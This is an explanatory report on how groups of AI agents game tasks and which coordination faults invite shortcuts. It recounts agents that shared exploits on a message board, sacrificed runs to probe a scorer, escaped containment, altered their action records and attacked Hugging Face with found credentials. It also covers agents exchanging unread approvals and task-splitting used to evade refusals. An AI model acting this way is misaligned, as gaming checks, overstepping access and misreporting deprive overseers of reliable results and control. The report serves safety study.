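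Coordination often broke down. At the Black Hat security conference, two OpenAI employees described agents that accidentally deleted one another's work and suspected one another of being impostors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*. Some agents proposed signing their posts with codes to show who had written them. The employees also described the two months before July, when agents had used an earlier board.

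Dividing the work was useful because each run was limited. An agent stopped once it had used a fixed number of tokens, as One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* explains, but its posts stayed on the board for others. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached the group's results alone, though nobody tested this with an agent given the same total number of tokens.

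#### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Several volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to exploit, to learn how the system would respond. If the experiment failed, the agent could not recover its program and would almost certainly fail its task. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. In a number of cases, the agent crashed or ended its own run, and useful information about how to cheat reached the board.

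The coordinator assigned some long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to take on these experiments. One recruiter pointed out to an agent that it was poisoned, so it would lose no score, and the result could save hundreds.

Why would this appeal to a group whose members had different tasks? They all expected to face the same scorer, so a cheat that worked for one would work for many. Suppose that an agent has a 10 percent chance of passing its own task. It gives that up for an experiment with a 2 percent chance of revealing a cheat, and the cheat would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 20 percentage points each. The expected gain to the group is

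$$0.02 \times 300 \times 0.2 = 1.2 \text{ passes},$$

at a cost of 0.1. For an agent with an impossible task, or one that believes itself poisoned, the cost is close to zero. These numbers are invented, but they show why the recruiters chose the agents they did, and why the sacrifices were often smaller than they sound.

This behaviour is the opposite of free riding, because the agent ruins its own run to help the group. Its score looks the same as that of an agent that failed honestly. If its experiment had yielded a working cheat, other agents' scores would have risen, though their runs might have contained nothing suspicious except a message they had read. Checking each agent's result in isolation would miss the connection.

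#### From the scorer to Hugging Face

Agents also broke out of the environment meant to contain them and tried to alter the records of their own actions, with some success in small trials. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents were looking there for other runs of ExploitGym, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for the site on the open internet and posted them to the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined the attack, and it accounted for roughly 60 percent of the messages and files on the board.

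Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents wanted to understand the scorer more than they wanted to steal answers. Many were already confident that their own tasks were impossible, so they had little interest in a legitimate solution. Activity dropped from 12 July onward, partly because so many runs had ended and partly because the attack seems to have turned up nothing useful about the scorer.

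Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, more than 90 percent joined it quickly. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead because they thought research into cheating would be widely useful to the other agents, and because they tended to help their peers. They may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

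### How firm the ExploitGym evidence is

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, they sampled 100 messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the main board. The copy of the board held about 1.2 million relevant entries, but most were fragments of files. The entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages once reassembled, with some left unclassified. OpenAI's employees spoke of hundreds of thousands of messages on the earlier board, but that figure may not be comparable if it counts fragments.

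The evidence for why the agents acted as they did is weaker. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, analyse most of them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

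OpenAI also had some influence over the account. It set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that they marked any other removal important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted and used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their substantive findings.

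Accounts differ on whether OpenAI knew, when it launched the July runs, that agents had already communicated through a board. According to Engadget's account of the conference talk, OpenAI discovered the earlier board and shut it down on 4 July, and the agents had found a new way to communicate by 8 July. According to TechRadar's summary of OpenAI's technical report, staff had not spotted the board when they rebuilt the software service, which had gone down under heavy use. One Useful Thing attributes the rebuilding to a separate security incident and adds that the people responsible had not understood how the agents were using the service. All three accounts agree that the agents' first board disappeared and that they made another within days.

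It is also unclear how the two OpenAI cases are related. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) think different groups of agents were involved, because those on the wiki were allowed to use the web, while those that attacked Hugging Face first had to escape from a restricted environment. Von Arx and colleagues call this probable. If they are right, agents at one company began pooling answers in at least two settings at around the same time.

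### What the cases can show about ordinary pipelines

PyBot is the case closest to the editor's olive-oil pipeline. Its agents were supposed to deal with one another, and approvals were a normal part of the work, so they could take the shortcut without breaking any barrier. The case shows that a server can enforce an approval rule without ensuring that anyone reviews the work. One experiment can't establish how often this happens, or whether reviewers with different instructions would have read the work.

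The wiki case bears on whether workers that an operator believes are separate really are. Suppose the editor asks two workers for independent estimates of the price rise and gives them separate folders. If both can write to the same web page, the folders don't guarantee independence. We can't tell from this case how common such posting is, because agents that never posted left no trace. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether most of the agents on the task posted or only a small fraction.

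The share of ExploitGym agents that used the board can at least be estimated roughly. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 percent of them, and the share was smaller if it launched more. The figure of over 90 percent for joining the attack on 11 July covers only agents that were already using the board at the time. We can't tell from these figures how agents that never found the board would have behaved if they had.

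That evaluation also differed greatly from an ordinary pipeline. The tasks were to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from doing so. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The investigators repeat OpenAI's description of this model as highly persistent. Some agents could run for days. A pipeline that researches olive oil would probably have fewer than ten agents and no reason to attack anyone, so the scale of the July events is a poor guide to its risks.

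The agents' response to one another is more likely to carry over to designed pipelines. Agents with unrelated tasks accepted work from a coordinator that had no authority over them, and some put its project ahead of the job they had been given. In a designed pipeline, workers are expected to accept assignments, and messages from the orchestrator and from other workers may arrive in the same folder. A worker that cannot tell them apart, or does not try, could drop its own part of the job at another worker's request while the orchestrator still depends on it. The July evidence makes this plausible for models trained to collaborate, but doesn't measure it when a legitimate orchestrator is also giving instructions.

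The law firm Steptoe, citing an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that agents in the institute's cyber tests also used a public code repository as a message board. Separate runs, most of them of Anthropic's Mythos 5, stored instructions and files there that later agents used. This shows that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but these were security tests too, so they don't show that it is common in everyday work.

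## Do groups of agents game their tasks more than single agents?

The message board and exchanged approval cases had no control group, so they don't show whether the same agents would have cheated less alone. Answering that requires measuring how often single agents and groups cheat, using the same method for both. Researchers have often measured this for single agents but very rarely for groups.

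### Rates for single agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models working alone on multi-step tasks, such as tracing a fault through server logs or training a small statistical model. Every task could be solved honestly. Each agent had 15 minutes and could run commands and Python code. A program then replayed the log of each run and looked for six kinds of exploit, including reading the grader's private files, editing the code that measures success, and faking the output of a skipped step.

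In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls without cheating. The agent listed the contents of its folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. The answers were correct, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit.

On the standard jobs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 triggered no exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 percent of the time. Thaman wrote harder versions that took more work to complete honestly but had the same loopholes. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, to 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and to 1.8 and 1.2 percent for the two Claude models.

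Longer tasks also produced more exploits. Thaman chained up to seven steps so that each needed the output of the one before. The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see. Thaman argues that shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can no longer check its own work.

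The AI safety company Gray Swan tested much newer models for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker counts it as reward hacking when a model exploits loopholes to score well without genuinely completing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the reward hacking rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It was 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose cheating CheatBench's instruction had not reduced. Fakti.bg gives the same figures. One lapse in 25 single attempts would be 4 percent, so a rate of 0.8 percent means Gray Swan either ran the scenarios several times or scored lapses by degree.

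The worst models' gaming rates of 14 and 63 percent don't show that gaming increased within a year, because they come from different benchmarks. A gaming rate is the share of opportunities to game that an agent takes, and each benchmark's designer chooses those opportunities. Thaman copied the layout of common test set-ups and planted no extra loopholes. If Gray Swan picked scenarios because they tempt models to cheat, its rates would be higher for that reason alone. Thaman also counts an agent that reads the grader's files and then does the work anyway, which the tracker's definition seems to exclude. Thaman tested none of the tracker's models that press reports name.

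Within each benchmark, though, the gaming rate varies enormously by model. Comparing a group built on one model with a single agent built on another would therefore reveal almost nothing about the effect of working in a group.

### One agent and several on BrowseComp

Anthropic compared a single agent with a group of agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that an agent answers by searching the web. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.6. The single agent could search, open pages and run code, with a limit of 10 million tokens per question. In the group, an orchestrator with no tools of its own delegated the work to subagents that had the same tools as the single agent.

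Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the results in its changelog. In March 2026 the company ran an improved program for detecting cheating on both sets of answers. The program flagged 3 unintended solutions from the single agent (0.24 percent of the questions) and 11 from the group (0.87 percent). Anthropic marked the single agent's three answers wrong. For the group, it blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 questions. The group still answered eight correctly, so it could find most of these answers without the leak.

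The two counts may not be directly comparable. Anthropic describes the single agent's three cases as "additional" ones that its original program had missed, so the single agent's total could be higher. The counts are also small. If each of the 14 flagged answers were equally likely to come from either arrangement, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3, in either direction, would still happen about 6 percent of the time.

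Even if the difference is real, it may have nothing to do with a greater willingness to cheat. An agent can only use a leaked answer if it comes across one, and the more pages it reads, the more likely that is. Let $m$ be the chance that a run meets leaked material and $u$ the chance that it uses the material once it has met it. The rate of unintended solutions is then

$$g = m \times u.$$

The changelog gives $g$ for each arrangement, but whether groups are more inclined to cheat depends on $u$. When leaks are rare, $m$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens spent on reading. If the group read $11/3$, or about 3.7, times as much as the single agent, exposure would account for the whole difference in $g$, and $u$ would be the same for both.

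The token limits don't show whether a group used more or fewer tokens than the single agent on a typical question. The orchestrator could use up to 1 million tokens and each subagent had a window of 200,000, so a group would need about 45 subagents with full windows to reach the single agent's limit of 10 million. But Anthropic notes that the single agent usually stopped well short of its limit.

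The web also changes between runs. Agents left answers on DseWiki for later agents to find. If agents also post answers to a benchmark's questions, agents in later runs may find more leaked answers, regardless of how many take part.

### Organisations of agents

In a larger experiment, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested for a different kind of failure. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where the most profitable solution was unethical.

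Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a bank asks how to make its lending more profitable and points out that its best customers include poor households that keep refinancing. The team had managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another until one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and instructions to simulate their discussion. Seven models graded each proposal for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how Claude models should behave.

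The other two tasks were for a software team with a project manager and several coders, who approved one another's work. The first was to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories were more popular. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

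With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, the single agents led by 2.92 points on the seven-point ethics scale. Some of that lead came from refusals, because a single agent that declines gets a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues left refusals out, the lead was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also preferred the single agents' work, giving it an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.38 for the teams' work. Only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how far raters agreed.

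The newer Claude Opus 4.5 made a large difference. Leaving out the constant terms, Shen and colleagues fitted the model

$$\text{score} = \beta_1 \cdot \text{team} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{newer} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{team} \times \text{newer}),$$

in which "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between a team and a single agent is $\beta_1$ for the older model and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ for the newer one. This separates a model that behaves better everywhere, which would show up in $\beta_2$, from one that loses less when it works in a team.

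| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two settings, but it stayed the same on the news task, where Opus 4.5 improved both equally. Outside the Opus models, Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but OpenAI's models did not show them consistently. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. GPT-5-mini's teams did worse than single agents on business goals because they often failed to send emails in the right format.

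#### Structure and prompts

In the consultancy experiments, Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none, and varied the share of agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics. The structure made little difference to the gap. A smaller share of agents with these prompts raised the ethics score and lowered the business score.

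Prompts probably matter more than structure within this sample, but telling agents to ignore ethics is a much stronger intervention than changing their email contacts. The bad prompts also can't explain the original gap, because the teams in the main comparison did not have them.

#### Is it gaming?

A low ethics score does not by itself mean that a team gamed its task. The bank wanted to target borrowers who paid a lot in fees, so a proposal that openly does this gives the client what it asked for. It breaks the developer's rules of conduct, but it doesn't pass off poor work as good.

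Some behaviour inside the teams was closer to gaming. In the software tasks, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a colleague's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one news run, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. This closely resembles the unread approval in the olive-oil pipeline.

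Other failures look more like miscoordination. In another news run, one agent wrote documentation promising to limit misinformation, while a second wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Neither had seen the other's work. The team's list was 88 percent misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent on the same task. The limit was 5 percent, so the single agent failed too. The designers had chosen the task because its ethical and business goals conflicted.

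### Why safe members need not make a safe group

Part of the difference between one agent and several is arithmetic. Suppose that an agent games any given part of a job with probability $p$, independently of the other parts. The chance that at least one of $n$ parts gets gamed is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which is 9.6 percent for $p = 0.02$ and $n = 5$. The sum is the same whether five agents do one part each or one agent does all five. By this calculation, a group games more only if it does more work, for example because two workers research the same prices. It may also game less. A verifier that catches 80 percent of the shortcuts would bring 9.6 percent down to 1.9 percent, but one that never opens a source would leave the rate where it was.

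A refusal ends the job when an agent works alone, but not always in a team. In the consultancy teams, agents that were willing to continue stopped emailing those that refused or raised concerns, so the final proposal reflected the views of the willing agents. A team can therefore carry out a request that most of its members would have refused.

Anderson (2026), writing on behalf of the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues more broadly that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. One such safety property is corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction or shutdown. If every worker in the olive-oil pipeline stops when told to, but the orchestrator replaces any worker that goes silent, the editor could stop each worker in turn without stopping the job.

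One of Anderson's examples is GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other copies of Claude carried out. Each copy saw only its own piece, so it had little reason to refuse. The consultancy interns who searched the web without considering what the proposal was for were in a similar position, though nobody had split their work to deceive them.

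The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for the argument, as Anderson partly concedes. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so, which suggests that the group made them behave worse. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have drawn the agents most inclined to cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* avoids this problem because the researchers decided which teams had a cheating peer.

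Safe agents can form an unsafe group, but the known incidents don't show that this is usual, because nobody reports a pipeline that behaves as well as its members. Opus 4.5's good conduct mostly carried over to groups in two of the three settings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also tentatively found that contact with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not make agents less safe. However, agents on a social network don't have to share a job or accept one another's work.

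### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The two direct comparisons kept the model and the task the same, but differed in other ways.

| | BrowseComp | AI organisations |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as failure | An unintended solution, such as a leaked answer | A low score against rules of conduct, or harm measured in the output |
| Effort allowed | 10 million tokens for one agent; 1 million for the orchestrator, plus 200,000 per subagent | Extra iterations for the single coder |
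| Main doubt | The counts may cover different cases | Breaking rules of conduct isn't necessarily gaming |

The most important thing to match when comparing groups with single agents is the number of tokens they use. Anderson describes an Anthropic test that compared a coordinated swarm of agents searching code for security weaknesses with independent agents that each searched their own section. For the same number of tokens, the two approaches found similar numbers of weaknesses. The swarm's apparent advantage came largely from using more tokens, and a group's apparently higher rate of gaming could too.

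Suppose the editor wants to know whether her pipeline cheats more than a single agent would. She could give the olive-oil article to one agent, to five agents that can't see one another's work, and to five that share a folder. All would use the same model, tools and total number of tokens, and a script would combine the isolated agents' work. The difference in cheating between the single agent and the isolated five is the effect of splitting the job. Any difference between the two groups of five comes from the agents' contact with one another.

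She could also plant the same leaked price report where every agent is sure to see it. That would set $m$ to 1, so the remaining differences would reflect only what agents do with a leak. She would have to clear the workspace between runs and keep the agents off public sites where earlier ones might have left something. Anderson notes that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, copies of Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

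Giving groups and single agents equal budgets is the right way to test whether working together makes agents more inclined to cheat. It doesn't show an editor how often her real pipeline will hand in a fake source, because that pipeline may use a much larger budget than a single agent would. If the larger budget leads to more cheating, she has to deal with it even if none of her agents has become less honest.

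Either test needs many runs when cheating is rare. If the true rates were 0.24 and 0.87 percent, an experimenter would need about 2,200 questions for each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. BrowseComp has a little over half that many.

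## Which faults in coordination lead agents to take shortcuts?

To change her pipeline, an editor needs to know which part of its design led its agents to cheat. Comparing groups with single agents doesn't show this. Research and engineers' reports point to six faults that can make a shortcut the easiest way for an agent to get its work accepted.

The easiest route here is the one that takes the fewest tokens on average to pass the acceptance test. If one attempt uses $c$ tokens and passes with probability $a$, an agent that retries until it passes will use $c/a$ tokens on average. In the olive-oil pipeline, honest price research might use 40,000 tokens per attempt and pass half the time, because some shop pages fail to load, so it would take 80,000 tokens on average. Inventing a price with a plausible link might use 1,000 tokens and always pass. These numbers are made up, and they only show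 which route takes fewer tokens, since many models take the honest one anyway. A fault in coordination widens the gap in tokens between the two routes.

The evidence that these faults lead to shortcuts varies in strength. It is experimental if researchers varied the fault, or something close to it, and compared the results. It is observational if someone saw the fault and the shortcut together in a running system. Without either kind of evidence, the connection is only plausible.

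### An impossible or underfunded task

If the harvest report is behind a paywall, no honest attempt to find this year's total can pass, so $a$ is zero. The worker replies that it could not get the figure. The script that checks its notes finds no figure or link and rejects the reply as it would an empty file, so the orchestrator sends the task back. On the third attempt, the worker takes a number from an old news story and cites the paywalled report, and the reply passes. A token budget too small to finish the honest route also makes $a$ zero.

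In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a case of this kind from Anthropic, in which he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agents were supposed to build it from scratch, and it was supposed to compile the Linux operating system. One part of Linux's start-up code must fit into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so the finished compiler calls GCC, an established compiler, for this step. Carlini calls this cheating. His program restarted the agents in an endless loop and told them to keep going until the work was perfect. Agents often kept notes on failed approaches, but they could not end the loop by declaring a task impossible.

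The ExploitGym agents, many of which had tasks with no solution, are a larger observational case. Thaman's work on harder tasks is experimental evidence that more work increases gaming, but those agents worked alone, and the experiment varied the amount of work, not the ways of reporting failure. *The Troy Moment* is closer to a pipeline because it kept the task impossible while varying what the agent learned from claimed authorities and from peers, and it also tested the same decision in a live multi-agent environment. It is plausible but not established that an accepted way to report failure would have stopped the cheating.

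### An acceptance test that checks only for an output

The script in the research stage checks for a link beside each figure, so a worker can pass with an invented figure and a guessed web address, without opening a source. The draft then has to match the notes, so the invented figure passes that check too. By the time the article reaches the verifier, the figure, note and link all agree, and the earlier stages are marked complete.

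This test fails a formal definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports it. A proxy is unhackable only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. In the earlier notation, any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\tilde r] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^*] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*].$$

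A worker that does the research but runs out of budget one time in five, and then hands in nothing, scores 0.8 on both the proxy and the true reward. A worker that always hands in an invented note scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Switching from the first worker to the second therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

The same paper applies this to loops in which an agent decides whether it has finished. The agent's verdict is then the proxy, and the paper argues that a more capable agent will satisfy that proxy more effectively while making no progress on the task.

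Most of the evidence that weak tests lead agents to take shortcuts is observational. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary after seeing that a script checked only the format, but there was no stricter script for comparison. Carlini concluded that the check must be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents arranged in a sequence estimated probabilities for markets, and in one case the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence from the earlier stages had any substance. That may have been an honest error, but the later stages would have accepted fabricated evidence just as easily.

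*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides some experimental evidence about what happens after a weak test. It put agents that had learned to hack rewards into teams with others, and found that an orchestrator could favour the hacking agents when assigning work, even if the orchestrator itself did not cheat. A hacked solution could also survive when a system combined several candidates. In the editor's pipeline, the worker whose invented notes always pass would look the most reliable and get the next job.

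### A shared workspace without provenance

Reading the shared folder before starting is sensible, because it shows a worker what the others have done. Suppose the price worker finds a file called "olive oil prices" with no author, date or list of sources. Copying it takes a few hundred tokens, and the script treats the copy the same as original research. If the file looks like an unfinished draft of its own, the worker may copy it without identifying this as a shortcut.

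The copy also misleads other agents later. The drafting worker sees the same unchecked price in two files and takes this as confirmation from two independent searches, and the verifier may do the same.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment that shows why authorship matters. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out when one scout's reports kept contradicting the others. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85 percent of the time, while the two Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

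To learn which scout was lying, the agent had to connect each report to its source. If the reports had been unsigned notes in a folder, even Mythos 5 could only have noticed that they disagreed. Anthropic did not test unsigned reports, so it is plausible but untested that leaving out the source causes harm. There is better evidence that agents use shared material, from the answers on DseWiki and from the experiment with reward-hacking agents, in which shared code and memory influenced stronger models.

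### A verifier that sees the worker's answer first

The verifier in the pipeline receives the finished draft, and perhaps the worker's explanation of how it reached each figure. It can return "pass" after opening 20 sources or after only judging whether the explanation is coherent. Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing, because the verifier has to explain each error and recheck the revised draft.

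Suppose that 30 percent of drafts contain a wrong figure and that a verifier working from the sources would catch 80 percent of these. If it instead adopts the worker's view with probability $\pi$, the share of all drafts that get through with an error is

$$0.3 \times \bigl(1 - 0.8(1-\pi)\bigr).$$

This is 6 percent when $\pi = 0$ and 18 percent when $\pi = 0.5$. The verifier has the same ability in both cases and reports the same verdict for a draft it has checked as for one it has only read.

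This fault has the strongest experimental support, at least for the effect of seeing another agent's answer. In conformity experiments by Hao and colleagues and by Ni and Zou, agents moved towards answers that their peers had given, including wrong ones. Shehata and Li propose a law under which independent reasoning decays exponentially with social pressure, which depends on factors including the peers' authority and whether they come from related models. The peers in their experiments were text in a prompt, so the law has not yet been tested with agents that can reply.

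In Anthropic's experiment on hidden facts, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and together these pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A verifier that finds one source conflicting with the group's account is in a similar position, because it has to set its own evidence against what every other agent accepts.

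None of these experiments used a verifier whose job was to find faults, and instructions to look for errors might weaken the effect. Extending the results to verifiers is reasonable but untested here.

### Approvals that are counted but not examined

Some pipelines publish only after two reviewers approve. The orchestrator counts "pass" verdicts, which a reviewer can write without reading anything. Each reviewer may also expect the other to do the reading.

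The number of approvals says nothing about the article unless reviewers are less likely to approve bad work than good work. Suppose that 70 percent of drafts are good, and that a careful reviewer approves 95 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that the draft is good by $0.95/0.20 = 4.75$. After two independent approvals the odds are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 4.75^2 \approx 53,$$

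or about 98 percent. If the reviewers approve everything, each approval multiplies the odds by 1. Two approvals, or 20, then leave the chance at 70 percent.

The evidence here is observational. PyBot's agents exchanged approvals under a rule that required them, and coders in the teams that Shen and colleagues studied approved work that conflicted with their own. No one examined the approvals of a matching team in either case. Reid and colleagues add the risk of monoculture collapse, in which agents that run on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Two reviewers built on one model might therefore miss the same error even if both read the draft. Their work is a risk analysis, but Kohli found that shared errors were common in a panel of judges.

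### Duplicated or unowned work

If the orchestrator asks both researchers for "background on prices", the second to start will find much of its work already done, and its easiest option is to copy the first worker's notes in different words. If nobody has the job of checking a doubtful figure, both can free ride by leaving it unchecked. They can still truthfully report that they have finished their own parts, and the orchestrator will see only completed stages.

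Agents can duplicate work even when they try to avoid it, as Carlini's compiler team did. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so no two agents could claim the same one. This worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests. But compiling Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. They made progress again only after Carlini divided the job by compiling most of Linux with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler.

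A rule in UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides that discusses the compiler, would have caught this. Let $R$ be the files that a task reads and $W$ those it writes. Tasks $A$ and $B$ conflict if

$$W_A \cap (R_B \cup W_B) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad W_B \cap (R_A \cup W_A) \neq \varnothing.$$

The rule misses some kinds of duplication. Two price researchers who write to separate files don't conflict under it, even though they do the same research. According to the slides, tasks can also depend on each other through a shared assumption even when their files differ.

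*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes a team of agents at Cursor, a company that makes software for programming with AI, in which nobody was responsible for hard problems. The agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, each checking what the others were doing and claiming a task. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress. Cursor then had planners create tasks and workers finish them, which Lin says solved most of the coordination problems.

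A steady stream of small changes can look like progress, but Lin doesn't report that the agents claimed to have done the hard work, so this is closer to free riding than to a shortcut. The evidence for neglected and repeated work is observational, and the link from there to gaming is only plausible. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies a likely mechanism, the diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could. The idea comes from research on human bystanders. The paper cites Naumov and Tao, who found in 2025 that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent this diffusion.

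### How common the faults are

The six faults come from reasoning about pipelines, so it is useful to compare them with categories drawn from records of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) develops such categories for popular open-source systems, defining failure as not achieving the task's intended objectives.

The annotators began with more than 150 traces (complete logs of runs) from five systems. The tasks included writing programs, fixing software and solving mathematics problems. Traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours labelling. They started without a list of failures. They labelled what they saw, compared the labels and grouped them until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure.

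Three annotators then labelled the same five traces independently. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rewrote the definitions over three rounds, with new traces each time, and reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model was then used for the labelling, and its labels agreed with those of the human experts at a kappa of 0.77. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes.

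| Category | Failure modes | Share of failures | When it could be gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring one's role; repeating finished steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 41.8% | The agent ignores a requirement that the check doesn't test |
| Coordination between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% | The agent reports one thing after doing another |
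| Verification | Stopping too early; checking partly or not at all; checking wrongly | 21.3% | The agent reports unfinished work or an unmade check as complete |

These shares come from the April 2025 edition, which covers more than 200 traces. A later edition with 1,642 traces gives 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5 percent. The first category's name is a little misleading, since an agent that ignores a clear instruction also counts as a specification failure.

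MAST's annotators recorded whether an agent had skipped a check, but not whether it claimed to have done one or whether the system accepted the result, so MAST does not measure gaming. Losing the conversation history, restarting, drifting off task and repeating finished steps are errors rather than gaming, because none of them helps an agent to pass. Repeated steps were the most common failure mode, at about 17 percent of failures. A wrong check is also an error if the agent did try to check. The clearest candidates for gaming are stopping too early and skipping all or part of a check. Together they made up only about one failure in seven, and some of those will have been honest mistakes.

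The taxonomy provides stronger evidence for some of these faults than for others. Weak tests, anchored verifiers and unexamined approvals would all fall under verification. Duplicated work would appear as repeated steps or ignored input, though an agent also repeats steps when it loses track of its own work. The taxonomy has no category for workspaces that don't record where their contents came from, perhaps because a copied answer that happens to be right would not count as a failure.

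The shares may not carry over to current systems. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are several generations old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the systems studied for MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of MAST's failure modes, including repeated steps and lost history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. In such a system, the most common failure in the table would disappear and the other shares would rise, even if the agents behaved no differently.

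### How individual quirks become group failures

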